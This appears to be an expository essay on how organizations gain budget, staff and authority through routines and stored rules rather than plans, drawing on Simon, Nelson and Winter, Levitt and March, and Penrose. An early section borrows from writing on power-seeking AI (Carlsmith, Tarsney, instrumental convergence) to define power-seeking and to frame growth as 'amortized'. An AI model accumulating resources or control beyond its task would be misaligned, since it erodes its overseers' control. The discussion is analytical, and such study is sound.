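# Organizational routines, bureaucratic budgets and the pursuit of power without a plan

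## What would it mean for an organization to seek power without planning to?

Firms and government agencies tend to gain money, staff and authority over time, and economists, political scientists and management scholars disagree about how much of this is intentional. In some theories, a manager or official sees an advantage in a larger organization and tries to build one. Other theories explain growth without such a plan. Repeating last year's procedure makes an organization slightly larger, or the organizations that happened to expand are the ones that survived to be studied.

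A budgeting lesson for city officials shows how little thought an expansion can require. Bland, Krueger and Shinkle's *Excel Exercise #1* asks students to prepare next year's request for a city's Development Department, which issues building permits and inspects construction. The student types a formula that multiplies this year's figure by 1.01 and copies it down a spreadsheet of the department's spending, so that the request for every line is one percent higher. Real budget offices also start from past budgets. Ramapo College's *General Budget Information* defines a new base budget as the old base plus permanent increases minus permanent decreases. The New Mexico Department of Finance and Administration's *Expansion vs. Base Increase Requests* (2026) sorts requests for more money into "base" increases for existing programs and "expansion" increases for new ones.

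Suppose the Development Department raises its request by one percent this way every year. After ten years the request is 10.5 percent higher, and after seventy it has doubled. An observer who saw only the totals might think the director is ambitious, when the director may never have thought about growth. Bland and colleagues do tell students that an analyst must use judgment in choosing the factor, and they use one percent only for practice. But a busy analyst could complete the form without using that judgment.

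### Power, growth and efficiency

Power-seeking is behaviour that increases an actor's resources or control beyond what its present task needs, whether or not anyone intends it. Many writers use the term more narrowly. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reserves it for "active efforts" to gain and maintain power. He contrasts such efforts with a faulty electrical grid system that, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of two towns. The fault does harm, but it gives the system no more control than it had, so the case falls outside the wider definition too. The spreadsheet might meet the wider definition, although nobody there is making any effort.

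A formula that adds one percent to a department's budget each year might give it more than its work requires, depending on prices and workload. If prices rise by two percent a year, the department can buy a little less each year. If permit applications double, one percent leaves it badly short. The formula gives the department more than it needs only when prices and workload hold steady. Identifying power-seeking therefore requires a measure of the work as well as the budget request. The work is easy enough to measure for building permits and much harder for something like public safety.

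Growth differs from the pursuit of power. A bakery that hires two more bakers because customers are queuing out of the door has grown because its work requires more people. If it bakes more loaves in the same ovens, it has become more efficient, and it may then grow because it can charge less. If it buys the only flour mill in town, it gains power over every other bakery there without selling any more bread. Popularity, efficiency and control often increase together in a successful firm, so a growing payroll is weak evidence of which one is causing the growth.

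Money, staff and authority are central to these arguments because they help with almost any goal. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. An agent with more options is more likely to have one that serves its goals. A parks director who wants trees and one who wants football pitches can both use a larger budget. Staff are nearly as flexible as cash. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1978) described an employer who hires a secretary without knowing which letters will need typing. The employment contract lets the employer decide later, and Simon compared its appeal to that of holding liquid resources when the future is uncertain. Authority works through other people. Builders, for example, have reason to stay on good terms with an office that can refuse them a permit.

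This reasoning has limits. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds an element of truth in the idea that power serves most goals, but shows that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, whether a department would gain more power from five more inspectors or from the right to set its own fees depends on what it wants to do. Even when power would be useful, an agent may not pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the others to the one that power would serve.

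Simon came across this kind of unambitious budget fight in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds jointly, and their heads argued continually over how to split the money between physical upkeep and play supervision. The two appeared to agree on the program's objectives, and Simon saw no sign that they were competing for power. They could not work out what another dollar would achieve if spent on upkeep or on supervision, so each relied on their own idea of a playground, either as a patch of green in a crowded city or as a place where children play with adult help.

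### Bounded rationality

The Milwaukee puzzle led Simon to the idea of bounded rationality, which describes how people try to choose well with limited information, time and ability to calculate. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that standard economic theory requires a decision-maker to assign a value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and, in the usual versions, know either what each action will bring or the probability of each result. He found no evidence that people perform these calculations when a choice is at all complex.

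Simon proposed that decision makers instead search until they find an acceptable option, which he called satisficing. For example, a homeowner who settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price takes the first offer above it and doesn't need to work out the best possible sale. The standard rises where good alternatives are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. Satisficing can save an enormous amount of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking only for lines that lead to clearly won positions, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100.

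On this view, large organizations are, in Simon's words, "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute". They divide problems among specialists, replace vague aims with measurable targets, and reuse answers. Simon and three co-authors had studied how a company facing fluctuating demand should decide how much to produce and how many people to employ. An exact solution often required more computation than was practical. If the company assumes that its costs follow a simple quadratic form, however, the best policy is a linear formula that is easy to compute. The formula is optimal under that assumption but at best satisfactory in practice.

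Economists answered with George Stigler's account of search as a cost to be weighed against its likely return, which turns the satisficer back into a maximizer. Simon responded that estimating the costs and returns of further search is itself a calculation, often in a situation already too complicated for calculation. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) recounts how the economist Ronald Heiner went further in 1983, arguing that when a problem's difficulty far exceeds a person's competence, simple rules generally do better over time than attempts at full optimization. A department that follows its rules can therefore be acting sensibly rather than lazily.

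### Direct and amortized optimization

Computer scientists call these two ways of reaching an answer direct and amortized optimization. Direct optimization solves each case afresh, while amortized optimization learns a mapping from cases to answers and then applies it. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an online essay from the AI company Conjecture, illustrates the direct kind with a game-playing program that searches a tree of possible moves before each turn. An amortized player would have learned from many past positions and their solutions, and would go straight from the current position to a move.

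The notation in Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, needs little adapting. Let x be a case, y a possible answer, and f(y; x) the cost of giving answer y in case x. Direct optimization finds, separately for every x,

y⋆(x) = the y that minimizes f(y; x).

Amortized optimization starts with a formula ŷ(x; θ), where θ stands for its adjustable settings, and chooses the settings once:

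θ⋆ = the θ that minimizes the average of f(ŷ(x; θ); x) over the cases expected.

From then on every new case gets the answer ŷ(x; θ⋆). Another method fits the formula to solved examples, by making the average squared gap between ŷ(x; θ) and y⋆(x) as small as possible. (Amos's overview diagram prints x where y⋆(x) belongs in that gap, and an early version of the Conjecture essay maximized a loss that it should have minimized.)

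In the Development Department, x is this year's spending on a budget line, and the formula multiplies x by θ, which is 1.01. Amos calls a model "fully amortized" if it never uses the objective f after training. The spreadsheet fits that description because nothing in the cell refers to whatever reason someone once had for choosing one percent. A "semi-amortized" model does use the objective, typically to improve its answer over several steps. An analyst who starts from 1.01 and then adjusts the lines that look wrong is doing something similar.

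The gain in speed explains the appeal. In one of Amos's examples, a trained model solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

The same arithmetic applies to an office. Suppose its staff need 40 hours to think through a decision, but could instead spend 200 hours developing a rule that takes 1 hour to apply. Over n decisions, deliberation takes 40n hours and the rule takes 200 + n. After five decisions, deliberation has still taken slightly less time, 200 hours compared with 205. After six, the rule has taken less, 206 hours compared with 240. After a hundred, the rule has taken 300 hours and deliberation 4,000.

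If the rule's answers are cruder, and each one needs 19 hours of repair later, the saving per decision drops from 39 hours to 20, and the rule saves time overall only from the eleventh decision. It is also hard to notice when the rule has become outdated, because checking it against a particular case takes the 40 hours of work that the rule was meant to save. An office could manage to check every tenth decision, which would add an average of only 4 hours to each, but nothing in the rule requires it to.

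### Plan, stored rule and selection

An organization can expand by plan, because someone works out that growth would benefit it, or by stored rule, because a standing procedure produces growth. Growth can also become common through selection, because organizations that grow outlast or outnumber the rest. The budget totals may look identical from outside in all three cases, but the organizations behave differently once growth stops benefiting them.

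Suppose the city council announces that any department asking for more than it got last year will lose a post. A director who has been planning for growth recalculates and submits a flat request, because a plan changes as soon as the planner learns of the new rule.

The spreadsheet keeps multiplying by 1.01 until someone edits the cell. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which projects United States federal spending for Congress, follows a similar rule on a much larger scale. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), CBO's standard method assumes that almost all annual funding will repeat each year and grow with inflation. The projection doesn't give any agency money, but the method rests on a 1985 budget law and stays in force until Congress changes that law, whereas a forecaster who worked out each year's figure afresh could change the assumption without a bill.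 The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Bias in the Baseline Act* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would make the projection assume that current levels of discretionary funding continue.

Selection can change a population without changing any of its members. Suppose a city has ten departments, five that never ask for a budget increase and five that always ask for 3 percent, so the average request is 1.5 percent. If the city closes three of the departments that never ask, the average among the remaining seven rises to 2.1 percent, even though no department has changed its habits and nobody need have wanted bigger requests.

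These signs can mislead. A rule may contain its own exceptions, such as "add one percent unless revenue fell", and will then respond to a bad year much as a planner would. An observer can tell the two apart only in a situation that the rule's author did not foresee. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* makes the same distinction for machines. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, whereas an amortized one depends on how well its learned mapping extends to unfamiliar cases. A planner can also look like a rule-follower. A director may keep asking for more, for example, because he or she expects the council to relent next year.

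Mixed cases are common. A city's finance director may deliberately choose a growth formula and then retire, leaving successors to apply it for decades without knowing why it was chosen. If cities with that formula then prosper while others merge or go bankrupt, all the routes have contributed. The question "did anyone intend this?" then has different answers for the formula's adoption, its yearly use and its spread.

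"Amortized power-seeking" is a later reading of the economics, not a phrase the economists used. Amos traces the computational sense of "amortization" to research on statistical inference from about 2013 onwards, more than half a century after Simon's article. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) credits the cognitive scientists Gershman and Goodman with the term "amortized inference", and explains it as doing the hard work once to avoid working out a difficult answer every time. Applied to a budget office, the word can make a rule sound better reasoned than it is, because it implies that somebody once thought the rule through. Some growth formulas may just be round numbers that nobody has had occasion to question.

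## How does an organization store past decisions in routines?

An organization stores far more of its past decisions in the way people work than in spreadsheets. Those decisions determine, for example, who reads a permit application first, which form goes to which desk, and how many sites an inspector visits in a day. Management scholars call such a way of working a routine, a repeated pattern of action that several people in an organization carry out largely without thinking it through again. Once someone writes a routine down or makes it official, it is a standard operating procedure.

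### From programs to routines

The idea grew out of a 1956 study by Richard Cyert, Herbert Simon and Donald Trow, in which an observer followed the decisions of one firm's executives for several months. Egidi (1995) recounts in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* that they found two kinds of decision. Some dealt with repetitive problems, such as quality control, for which the alternatives were already known. Others dealt with unfamiliar questions about the firm's strategy, and executives first had to search for the knowledge they needed to choose.

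James March and Simon, in *Organizations* (1958), called ready-made responses to familiar problems "performance programs". A program might specify the quantity and quality of an employee's work, which also made it a means of control. Cyert and March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) described standard operating procedures for performing tasks, keeping records and planning. Felin and Foss (2004), in *Organizational Routines*, stress that people consciously designed both the programs and the procedures, and revised them after seeing how they worked.

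Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter loosened that connection in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Winter (2016) writes in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that the textbook economics they were arguing against treats a firm as one rational person and ignores what happens inside it. Nelson and Winter instead described the firm through its routines, which they said have three functions.

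Routines hold an organization's skills. Nelson and Winter began with individual skills, such as riding a bicycle, which people perform smoothly without being able to explain how. Similarly, a permit office can process applications even though no single employee could write down the whole process.

Routines serve as an organization's memory. Each clerk knows one part of a procedure and the signals to perform it, such as a folder arriving with a blue slip. The clerks preserve the procedure by carrying it out, and none of them needs to know all of it. If an office stops handling some type of permit for ten years, it may lose the ability to do so, even if it still has the manual.

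The third function of routines is to keep a truce. A supervisor may want ten inspections a day while the inspectors would prefer six, but both sides put up with the customary eight because neither wants to reopen the argument. Nelson and Winter thought that fear of breaking such truces keeps organizations to their existing routines. Unlike forgetfulness, this fear can explain why a routine persists after everyone involved knows it is out of date. For example, a director who wanted to replace the one percent rule with a judgement about each budget line would have to tell some sections that they deserve less than others.

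### Learning from history

Levitt and March (1988) argue in *Organizational Learning* that organizations learn by encoding inferences from history into routines. They use the word broadly, for forms, rules, strategies and technologies as well as the beliefs that support them. Routines let staff use a lesson without having lived through the events behind it. For example, if a city began requiring a second signature on plans for large garages after one collapsed, a clerk thirty years later could collect both signatures without having heard of the collapse.

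In this account, routines change in two ways. People use a routine more after it meets a target and less after it fails, or they search among alternatives and adopt a better one when they find it. Both depend on what the organization counts as success, and Levitt and March doubt that organizations judge it well. When times are very good, almost any routine meets its target, so the organization becomes committed to whatever it happened to be doing. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning. For example, a firm that hired heavily during a boom could conclude that heavy hiring works.

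Storing past decisions in routines resembles amortized optimization, because past cases set the rule that people apply to new ones. Amos's programs, however, learn from many cases, with a stated objective that scores every answer. An organization may have only three or four cases, and its managers may disagree about which of them were successes.

### The competency trap

Practice makes a procedure cheaper to use, which can keep an organization from adopting a better one. In the 1930s and during the Second World War, researchers found that the labour needed to build an airframe fell as a manufacturer built more of them. Levitt and March summarize the pattern as

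Cₙ = C₁n⁻ᵃ,

where C₁ is the labour cost of the first airframe, Cₙ is the cost of the nth, and a measures how quickly the cost falls.

Suppose a permit office follows the same curve. Its present procedure took 100 hours the first time, and every doubling of experience has cut the time by 20 percent (a is then about 0.32), so the sixteenth use took 41 hours. A new procedure would take 20 percent less time than the old one at the same level of experience, but its first use takes 80 hours because nobody has practised it. An office that tries it once will compare 80 hours with 41 and go back to the old procedure.

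If the office kept using the new procedure, it would be as fast as the old one on its sixteenth use, when either would take 33 hours. The office would need nearly seventy uses to recover the extra hours it had spent learning. The more practice it has had with the old procedure, the longer this takes. After 100 uses of the old procedure, it would need 100 uses of the new one just to match the old one's speed.

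Levitt and March call this a competency trap. An organization gets good results with an inferior procedure, so it uses that procedure more and never gains enough experience with the superior one to make it worth using. Whether the permit office is trapped depends on how many cases lie ahead. If it expects only twenty more, it should keep the old procedure. Trial and error doesn't account for the number of cases left, so it would lead the office to keep the old procedure even if it expected two thousand.

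The arithmetic also fits the conditions that Levitt and March set out. They expect an office to adopt a new procedure if it is much better, and one that took 40 hours on its first use would beat the old one at once. An office is less likely to get stuck with the worse procedure if it learns the new one quickly, but more likely if it quickly learns which one to prefer, because it then chooses before it has practised the alternative. Their examples are the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine. The keyboard is a doubtful example, since the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for a better layout was weak.

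### Target the Two

Outside a laboratory, a competency trap is hard to distinguish from a sensible reluctance to retrain. In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) had pairs of people play a card game repeatedly and observed routines forming from scratch.

Target the Two uses six cards, the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts and of clubs. Each of the two players holds one card. The other four lie on the board, one face up on the Target space, one face up on the Up space, and two face down. On each turn, a player swaps their card for one on the board or passes. A hand ends when either player puts the 2 of hearts on the Target. One player, the Colorkeeper, may swap with the Target only if the two cards have the same colour, and the other, the Numberkeeper, only if they have the same number. The players may not talk. A session allows forty minutes for forty hands,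 and every move costs the pair money.

If the Target shows the 4 of clubs, the Colorkeeper can put the 2 of clubs there, and the Numberkeeper can then replace it with the 2 of hearts. Researchers call this strategy 422, after the numbers that appear on the Target. In the other strategy, 442, the Numberkeeper puts down the 4 of hearts and the Colorkeeper finishes with the 2 of hearts. The deal determines which strategy takes fewer moves.

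Cohen and Bacdayan looked for four signs of a routine: speed, reliability, repeated sequences of moves, and occasional use of a suboptimal sequence. Egidi and Narduzzo, in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, report that all four were statistically significant. The median pair solved more than a quarter of its hands with a single pattern, in which both players took the Up card, the third move could be anything, and the fourth was a swap with the Target. Pairs that relied more on this pattern tended to use more moves over the session. According to Cohen (2012), in *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action*, experienced players got their next card ready while waiting for the move they expected from their partner.

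Cohen and Bacdayan attributed these results to procedural memory, the memory for how to do things. It works quickly, fades slowly and is hard to put into words, and a situation that only looks familiar can trigger it. Players did reuse sequences that no longer suited the hand they were playing. Cohen's favourite illustration comes from Graham Allison's history of the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet soldiers landing in Havana had orders to wear civilian clothes so that nobody would notice them. They wore the clothes but still formed neat ranks on the dock and marched away.

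Groups differ in how well they revise their routines. In *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*, Wollersheim and Heimeriks had 168 people play an extended version of the game. After pairs had settled into a routine, the experimenters told them without warning to swap roles and gave them a different goal. They classed pairs as more or less adaptable by how many hands and moves each needed to adjust, then merged pairs into groups of four on that basis. The more adaptable groups deliberated more and chose more suitable sequences.

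Egidi and Narduzzo deliberately used the game to create a competency trap. Leaving aside the easiest deals, there are 120 possible starting positions. The 422 strategy is shorter in 54 of them, 442 is shorter in another 54, and neither is shorter in the remaining 12. Sixty pairs took part in two groups, one trained on hands that favoured 422 and the other on hands that favoured 442. All the pairs then played the same 27 random hands.

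The two groups went on playing differently. On almost every one of the shared hands, most pairs in each group used the strategy they had learned first, even with identical cards in front of them. Egidi and Narduzzo sorted 58 of the pairs by the moves they made:

| How the pair played the last 27 hands | Pairs | Hands played with 422 | Moves per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck to 422 | 12 | 92% | 6.1 |
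| Stuck to 442 | 15 | 14% | 6.0 |
| Used both strategies in coordination | 11 | 42% | 6.2 |
| Helped the partner before themselves | 12 | 60% | 6.6 |
| Coordinated poorly | 8 | 24% | 6.1 |

Of the 58 pairs, 27 had locked themselves into one strategy. In Egidi's earlier run of the game, with 32 pairs and no slanted training, only a few did. The early hands therefore had a lasting effect on how the pairs played, although the later hands did not depend on them.

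The pairs that stuck to one strategy needed no more moves than the pairs that used both. Switching can cause mistakes because a partner has to notice the switch. When the Colorkeeper takes the Up card, the Numberkeeper may not know whether the Colorkeeper wanted that card or was uncovering another one. A pair that always plays 422 never has this doubt. Over these 27 hands, the fixed strategy wasted some moves but prevented enough mistakes to roughly make up for them.

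In *Target-the-Two*, Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2022) ran the game at a folk music festival in southern Italy in 2017. Each of the 480 people they recruited played both roles alone on a tablet. The first 16 hands all favoured one strategy, and the next 16 were random. The best of the 20 players in each session won €50. About a third of the players had been drinking, which made no clear difference to how well they played.

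About 27 percent of the players who got past the training hands used their training strategy in at least three quarters of the hands that followed. Since these players had no partner to coordinate with, some of the lock-in must come from individual habit. The lower share doesn't show that partners cause the rest, because the festival players were a different group and the researchers measured lock-in differently. Most of the festival players also never mastered the game, and only 10 percent used the right strategy in at least three quarters of the training hands. Sticking to one strategy helped the players who had not mastered the game, mainly by making them faster. Among players who had mastered it, the flexible ones needed fewer moves but took longer, and the two styles worked about equally well overall.

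These experiments support Nelson and Winter's claims about skill and memory, but they cannot test the idea of a truce. The two-player games paid partners jointly and the festival players had no partner, so nobody had a conflict to settle.

### Judgement and individual choice

In 2003, Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland objected that people in offices have more room to improvise than card players do. They distinguished the general idea of a routine, such as "how we hire people here", from what particular people do on a particular occasion. Each occasion calls for judgement, and enough improvisation can change the general idea. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) likewise call routines paradoxical, because scholars have credited them with keeping organizations stable but have also observed routines changing. Wollersheim and Heimeriks cite a field study of a high-tech company by Jennifer Howard-Grenville,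 who found that its "roadmapping" routine was both persistent and flexible.

Egidi and Narduzzo's analysis partly answers this. A player who follows 422 rigidly will make very different moves from one deal to the next, because the cards start in different places. A fixed rule can therefore produce varied behaviour, which an observer who recorded only the moves might mistake for improvisation. This does not explain how the rule itself changes, as it did for the pairs that discovered the second strategy during the last 27 hands. Cohen accepts that habits can adapt to their context and that people can deliberately reshape them, often with difficulty.

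Felin and Foss object that the concept of routines hides individual choice. March, Simon and Cyert built their theories from individuals who choose with limited rationality. In Felin and Foss's reading, Nelson and Winter instead used individual skill as a metaphor for what organizations do, and later writers treated the routine as a starting point that needed no explanation. Such a theory cannot explain where a routine came from, or show whether a firm does well because of its routines or because of the people it hired. The blog post *Michael Cohen on Routines* (Organizations and Markets, 2007) similarly complains that writers on routines dwell on habit and neglect the decisions that Cyert and March emphasized.

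Cohen answers by looking for the foundation in individual psychology, in habit and procedural memory. The card games give this some support, since Egidi traced a pair's joint routine to a few simple rules that each player followed. Nobody had planned the players' moves, but they fitted together as if "made according to a single plan", a phrase Egidi takes from Friedrich Hayek. But habit does not answer the whole objection, because someone in a real organization hires the staff, sets the targets and decides which routines to enforce. Simon maintained that establishing a rule is a rational decision, and that any account of an organization's rationality has to include it.

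### Routines and growth

A routine need not make an organization larger. A budget office that multiplies every line by 1.00 or 0.99 is following a routine just as much as one that multiplies by 1.01. In Target the Two, the players had nothing to accumulate, and they developed their routines under a payment scheme that rewarded using fewer moves.

Levitt and March come closest to linking routines to growth. They note that learning brings increasing returns to experience, and so typically to scale, which gives a practised organization a reason to take on more work of the same kind. This does not mean the organization will seek more staff or money than the work needs. The permit office that cut its procedure from 100 hours to 41 could handle the same applications with fewer than half the people, or it could keep everyone and look for other work for them. The permit procedure does not determine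 which option the office chooses.

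## Why do unused managerial resources push a firm to grow?

A permit office that learns to do its work in less than half the time has to do something with the hours it saves. The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a well-run business in this position will look for more work. Its managers have spare time and know the business better than they used to, so expansion seems to cost the firm little.

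Penrose came to the subject through a research project on how firms grow. According to *Edith T. Penrose* (Pattit, Pattit and Spender, 2024), she concluded after nine months of reading that the standard theory of the firm was of little use for studying growth. In a 1984 lecture, she recalled that the economists' firm "had no 'insides', so to speak" (quoted in Michie and Oughton, 2024, *Edith Penrose's influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy*).

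### Where spare services come from

Penrose describes a firm as a collection of people and things, such as a chemist, a warehouse or a machine, under one administration. The firm uses the productive services of these resources, meaning what each can do for it. The same chemist can test explosives, improve a lacquer or advise a customer. Kor and Mahoney (2004), in *Edith Penrose's (1959) Contributions to the Resource-based View of Strategic Management*, stress that two firms with identical resources can get different services from them, because the services depend on what the managers know how to do.

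Running the business adds to that knowledge. A chemist who works with one material for years learns other uses for it. Work that once needed thought also becomes routine and takes less time. The one-hour rule in the earlier example saved an office 3,700 hours over a hundred decisions, and the office still employs the people who used to spend those hours deliberating.

Pitelis (2007) explains in *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)* that managers' unused time costs a firm almost nothing to use, because the firm has already paid for it. Suppose a manager earns $100,000 a year, and a new product would take half of a manager's time and bring in $30,000 before management costs. A firm that had to hire someone for the job would pay $50,000 and lose $20,000, but a firm whose manager already has half the week free would gain $30,000. Once the new product is running smoothly, the manager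 has time to spare again and has learned about another market.

The time is free only if the firm intends to keep the manager full-time. Cutting the job to half-time would save $50,000, which is better than earning $30,000. Penrose held that a new activity succeeds only if it is a better use of the firm's resources than any alternative. A firm may still have good reason to keep the manager, who knows things about the company that a replacement would take years to learn. Michie and Oughton use the same reasoning to explain why firms keep staff in a recession.

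### Why a firm never uses everything it has

Even without learning, a firm would find it hard to use all its resources fully, because many of them come only in large units. Suppose a bottling firm has one type of machine that fills 6,000 bottles a day and another that labels 10,000. Both types are fully used only when daily output is a multiple of both numbers, and the smallest such output is 30,000 bottles. If one manager can supervise the production of 40,000 bottles a day, the smallest output that fully uses both the machines and the managers rises to 120,000.

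| Bottles a day | Filling machines (idle capacity) | Labelling machines (idle capacity) | Managers (idle capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1 (0) | 1 (4,000) | 1 (34,000) |
| 10,000 | 2 (2,000) | 1 (0) | 1 (30,000) |
| 30,000 | 5 (0) | 3 (0) | 1 (10,000) |
| 40,000 | 7 (2,000) | 4 (0) | 1 (0) |
| 120,000 | 20 (0) | 12 (0) | 3 (0) |

At almost every size, a firm could produce more with some resource it already has. A real firm has hundreds of such resources, so the output that would use them all fully is far beyond its reach. That output also changes as managers learn. If a firm's three managers can each supervise 50,000 bottles by the time it produces 120,000, they can handle another 30,000, and the output that would use everything fully is now 150,000.

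This arithmetic shows that a firm will nearly always have spare capacity, but it can tolerate some. The small bottler could leave its labelling machine idle for part of the day or label bottles for a neighbour. Managers' spare time is harder to rent out, since much of what they know is useful only in their own firm.

### The limit on the rate of growth

Managers also limit how fast a firm can expand. Existing managers have to plan an expansion, choose the new managers it requires and work alongside them until they know the business. Even experienced managers hired from outside have not yet worked in this firm with these colleagues. Rapid growth therefore takes up the time of the managers needed for further growth, and the firm's growth then slows. Economists call this the Penrose effect.

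A simple formula captures the idea:

g = (M − R) / c,

where g is the firm's growth in percent, M is the hours of management it has in a year, R is the hours that its current operations take, and c is the hours that each percentage point of growth takes. Ten managers who work 2,000 hours each provide 20,000 hours. If current operations take 16,000 and each percentage point of growth takes 800, the firm can grow by 5 percent. A bank loan will not help it grow faster unless the money somehow saves managers' time.

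Suppose the firm tries to grow by 10 percent anyway. It needs 8,000 hours for the expansion and takes 4,000 of them from current operations. If the managers must spend an extra 4,000 hours the next year on neglected orders and half-trained recruits, they have no time left for expansion, and the firm does not grow. After two years it has grown by 10 percent, slightly less than a firm that grew by 5 percent in both years.

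The limit loosens as recruits become useful, which raises M, and as work becomes routine, which lowers R. If practice cut the time for current operations from 16,000 hours to 14,400, the firm could grow by 7 percent. The theory therefore limits how fast a firm can grow but not how large it can become. However, the formula leaves out customers. *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory* (Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson, 2007) points out that Penrose assumed there would always be opportunities to expand, which was easier to believe of manufacturers in the 1950s than it is now.

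### The Hercules Powder Company

Penrose (1960), in *The Growth of the Firm*, traced this process over four decades at the Hercules Powder Company, which was formed when federal courts broke up the explosives maker DuPont in an antitrust case. Hercules started in 1913 with a thousand employees and nine plants, all making explosives. By 1956 it had 11,365 employees, an average increase of about 5.8 percent a year, and supplied chemicals to makers of paint, paper, plastics and insecticides. It paid for nearly all of this growth out of its own profits and bought only eight small companies.

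When the First World War ended, demand for explosives collapsed, and Hercules had more plant, staff and money than its business could use. In 1919 it set up a research department to find other things to make. Hercules already made nitrocellulose for explosives, and a soluble form of it was used in lacquers, particularly for cars. The company's output of the soluble form rose from 100,000 pounds in 1918 to 28 million in 1944.

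The research department also proposed extracting rosin and turpentine from pine stumps. Hercules had chemists who could purify the rosin, and it could use its own dynamite to blast the stumps out of the ground. Managers expected wartime logging to cause a long shortage of rosin from living trees. But new trees grew, the price fell, and the business lost money for many years. Hercules nearly gave it up before its chemists found ways to turn the rosin into products that sold.

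During the Second World War, Hercules began making a cellulose gum called CMC to replace a lubricant it could no longer get. The gum had remarkable properties, but nobody at the company was sure how American industry would use it, so Hercules placed advertisements in trade papers asking, "What do you see in CMC?" Customers wanted it for ice cream, lotions and the mud used in drilling oil wells. Penrose thought this was an almost perfect example of a firm creating demand in order to use a resource it already had.

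Hercules's knowledge also limited where it expanded. When cheap polystyrene began to displace one of its plastics, the company stayed out of polystyrene because it had little experience with petrochemicals.

The case fits the theory closely, but Penrose had used it to develop the theory and chose it as an illustration. She spent six weeks inside the company in 1954 with the full cooperation of its staff, so she could learn how its managers explained their choices, but not what a similar company would have done. The spare capacity of 1919 came more from the end of the war than from anything the managers had learned, and another firm might have closed plants and shrunk. The case also can't account for companies that diversified as boldly and failed, since they would not have survived to be studied in 1954.

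### Statistical tests of the Penrose effect

Most studies test whether a firm that grows quickly in one year grows more slowly in the next. The newest large one, *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026), repeated a 2011 Swedish study with Dutch data. Both measured growth in employees, excluding those who joined through acquisitions. Ten extra percentage points of growth in one year went with about one point less growth the next year in the Swedish data and 4.4 points less in the Dutch data.

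| | Sweden, 1987–1996 | Netherlands, 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 11,525 | 144,705 |
| Yearly observations per firm | about 9 | about 4.2 |
| Effect of last year's growth on this year's | −0.096 | −0.440 |
| Effect that pure chance would produce | about −0.11 | about −0.24 |

The last row roughly corrects for a known bias in regressions that compare each year's growth with the firm's own average. When a firm has only a few years of data, one very good year pulls up the average and makes the other years look poor, even if growth is entirely random. The economist Stephen Nickell analysed this bias in 1981. In the simplest case, chance alone gives a coefficient of −1/T, where T is the number of years of data per firm. The Swedish figure is no bigger than that, but the Dutch figure is, so a real slowdown probably remains in the Dutch data. The correction cannot be exact because the actual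 regressions include other variables.

Lockett and colleagues' 2007 paper was an early version of the Swedish study and used a method designed to avoid this bias. Among the 6,433 firms that had grown over the decade, past growth had no statistically significant effect when they included every year. The effect was significant only when they limited the analysis to years in which a firm was growing. They defend this restriction by arguing that Penrose was writing about growing firms, but selecting years by growth, the outcome under study, can distort the result.

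In the Dutch data, the slowdown was larger for small firms (−0.498) than for large ones (−0.299), as expected if small firms have few managers to spare. But the line between small and large was only about 11 employees, and growth at that size can slow without any strain on managers. A firm of ten that hires one person grows by 10 percent, and if it needs nobody new the next year, its growth falls to zero.

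Slower growth after a burst could also mean that a firm has used up its easiest opportunities. Lockett and colleagues lean towards this explanation and cite the economist Paul Geroski's doubt that the cost of absorbing new managers is large enough to matter much. The evidence on acquisitions does not settle the question, because an acquisition brings in both new managers and new opportunities. Swedish firms grew faster the year after buying another company. Dutch firms grew slightly more slowly at first and faster two to four years later, perhaps because their managers needed time to absorb the purchase.

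Tan and Mahoney (2005) studied Japanese manufacturers that entered the United States. Those that initially sent more expatriates were able to keep growing from one period to the next, while those in highly uncertain markets were less able to. Expatriates have the experience of the firm that Penrose thought was scarce, so this supports her explanation over the alternative that firms ran out of opportunities. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company that expects to grow for years has reason to send more people. Another study of Japanese firms, *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, found that growth slowed in industries where much of the necessary knowledge is hard to put into words, which would make new managers slow to train.

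Gander (2010), in *The managerial limit to the growth of Firms revisited*, found that managerial resources in the United States grew faster than firms did between 2003 and 2006. This is consistent with the idea that expansion takes extra management, but also with the idea that managers like to hire more managers. Lai (2025), in *The Penrose Effect in a Global Semiconductor Industry*, reported that rapid expansion tended to lead to stagnation among 163 semiconductor firms. The slowdown appears in several countries and industries, but its size is uncertain, and the evidence that managers cause it comes from only a few studies.

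Lucini-Paioni and colleagues expect AI to ease the bottleneck by helping managers solve problems and coordinate their work. That would lower both R and c in the formula.

### Slack

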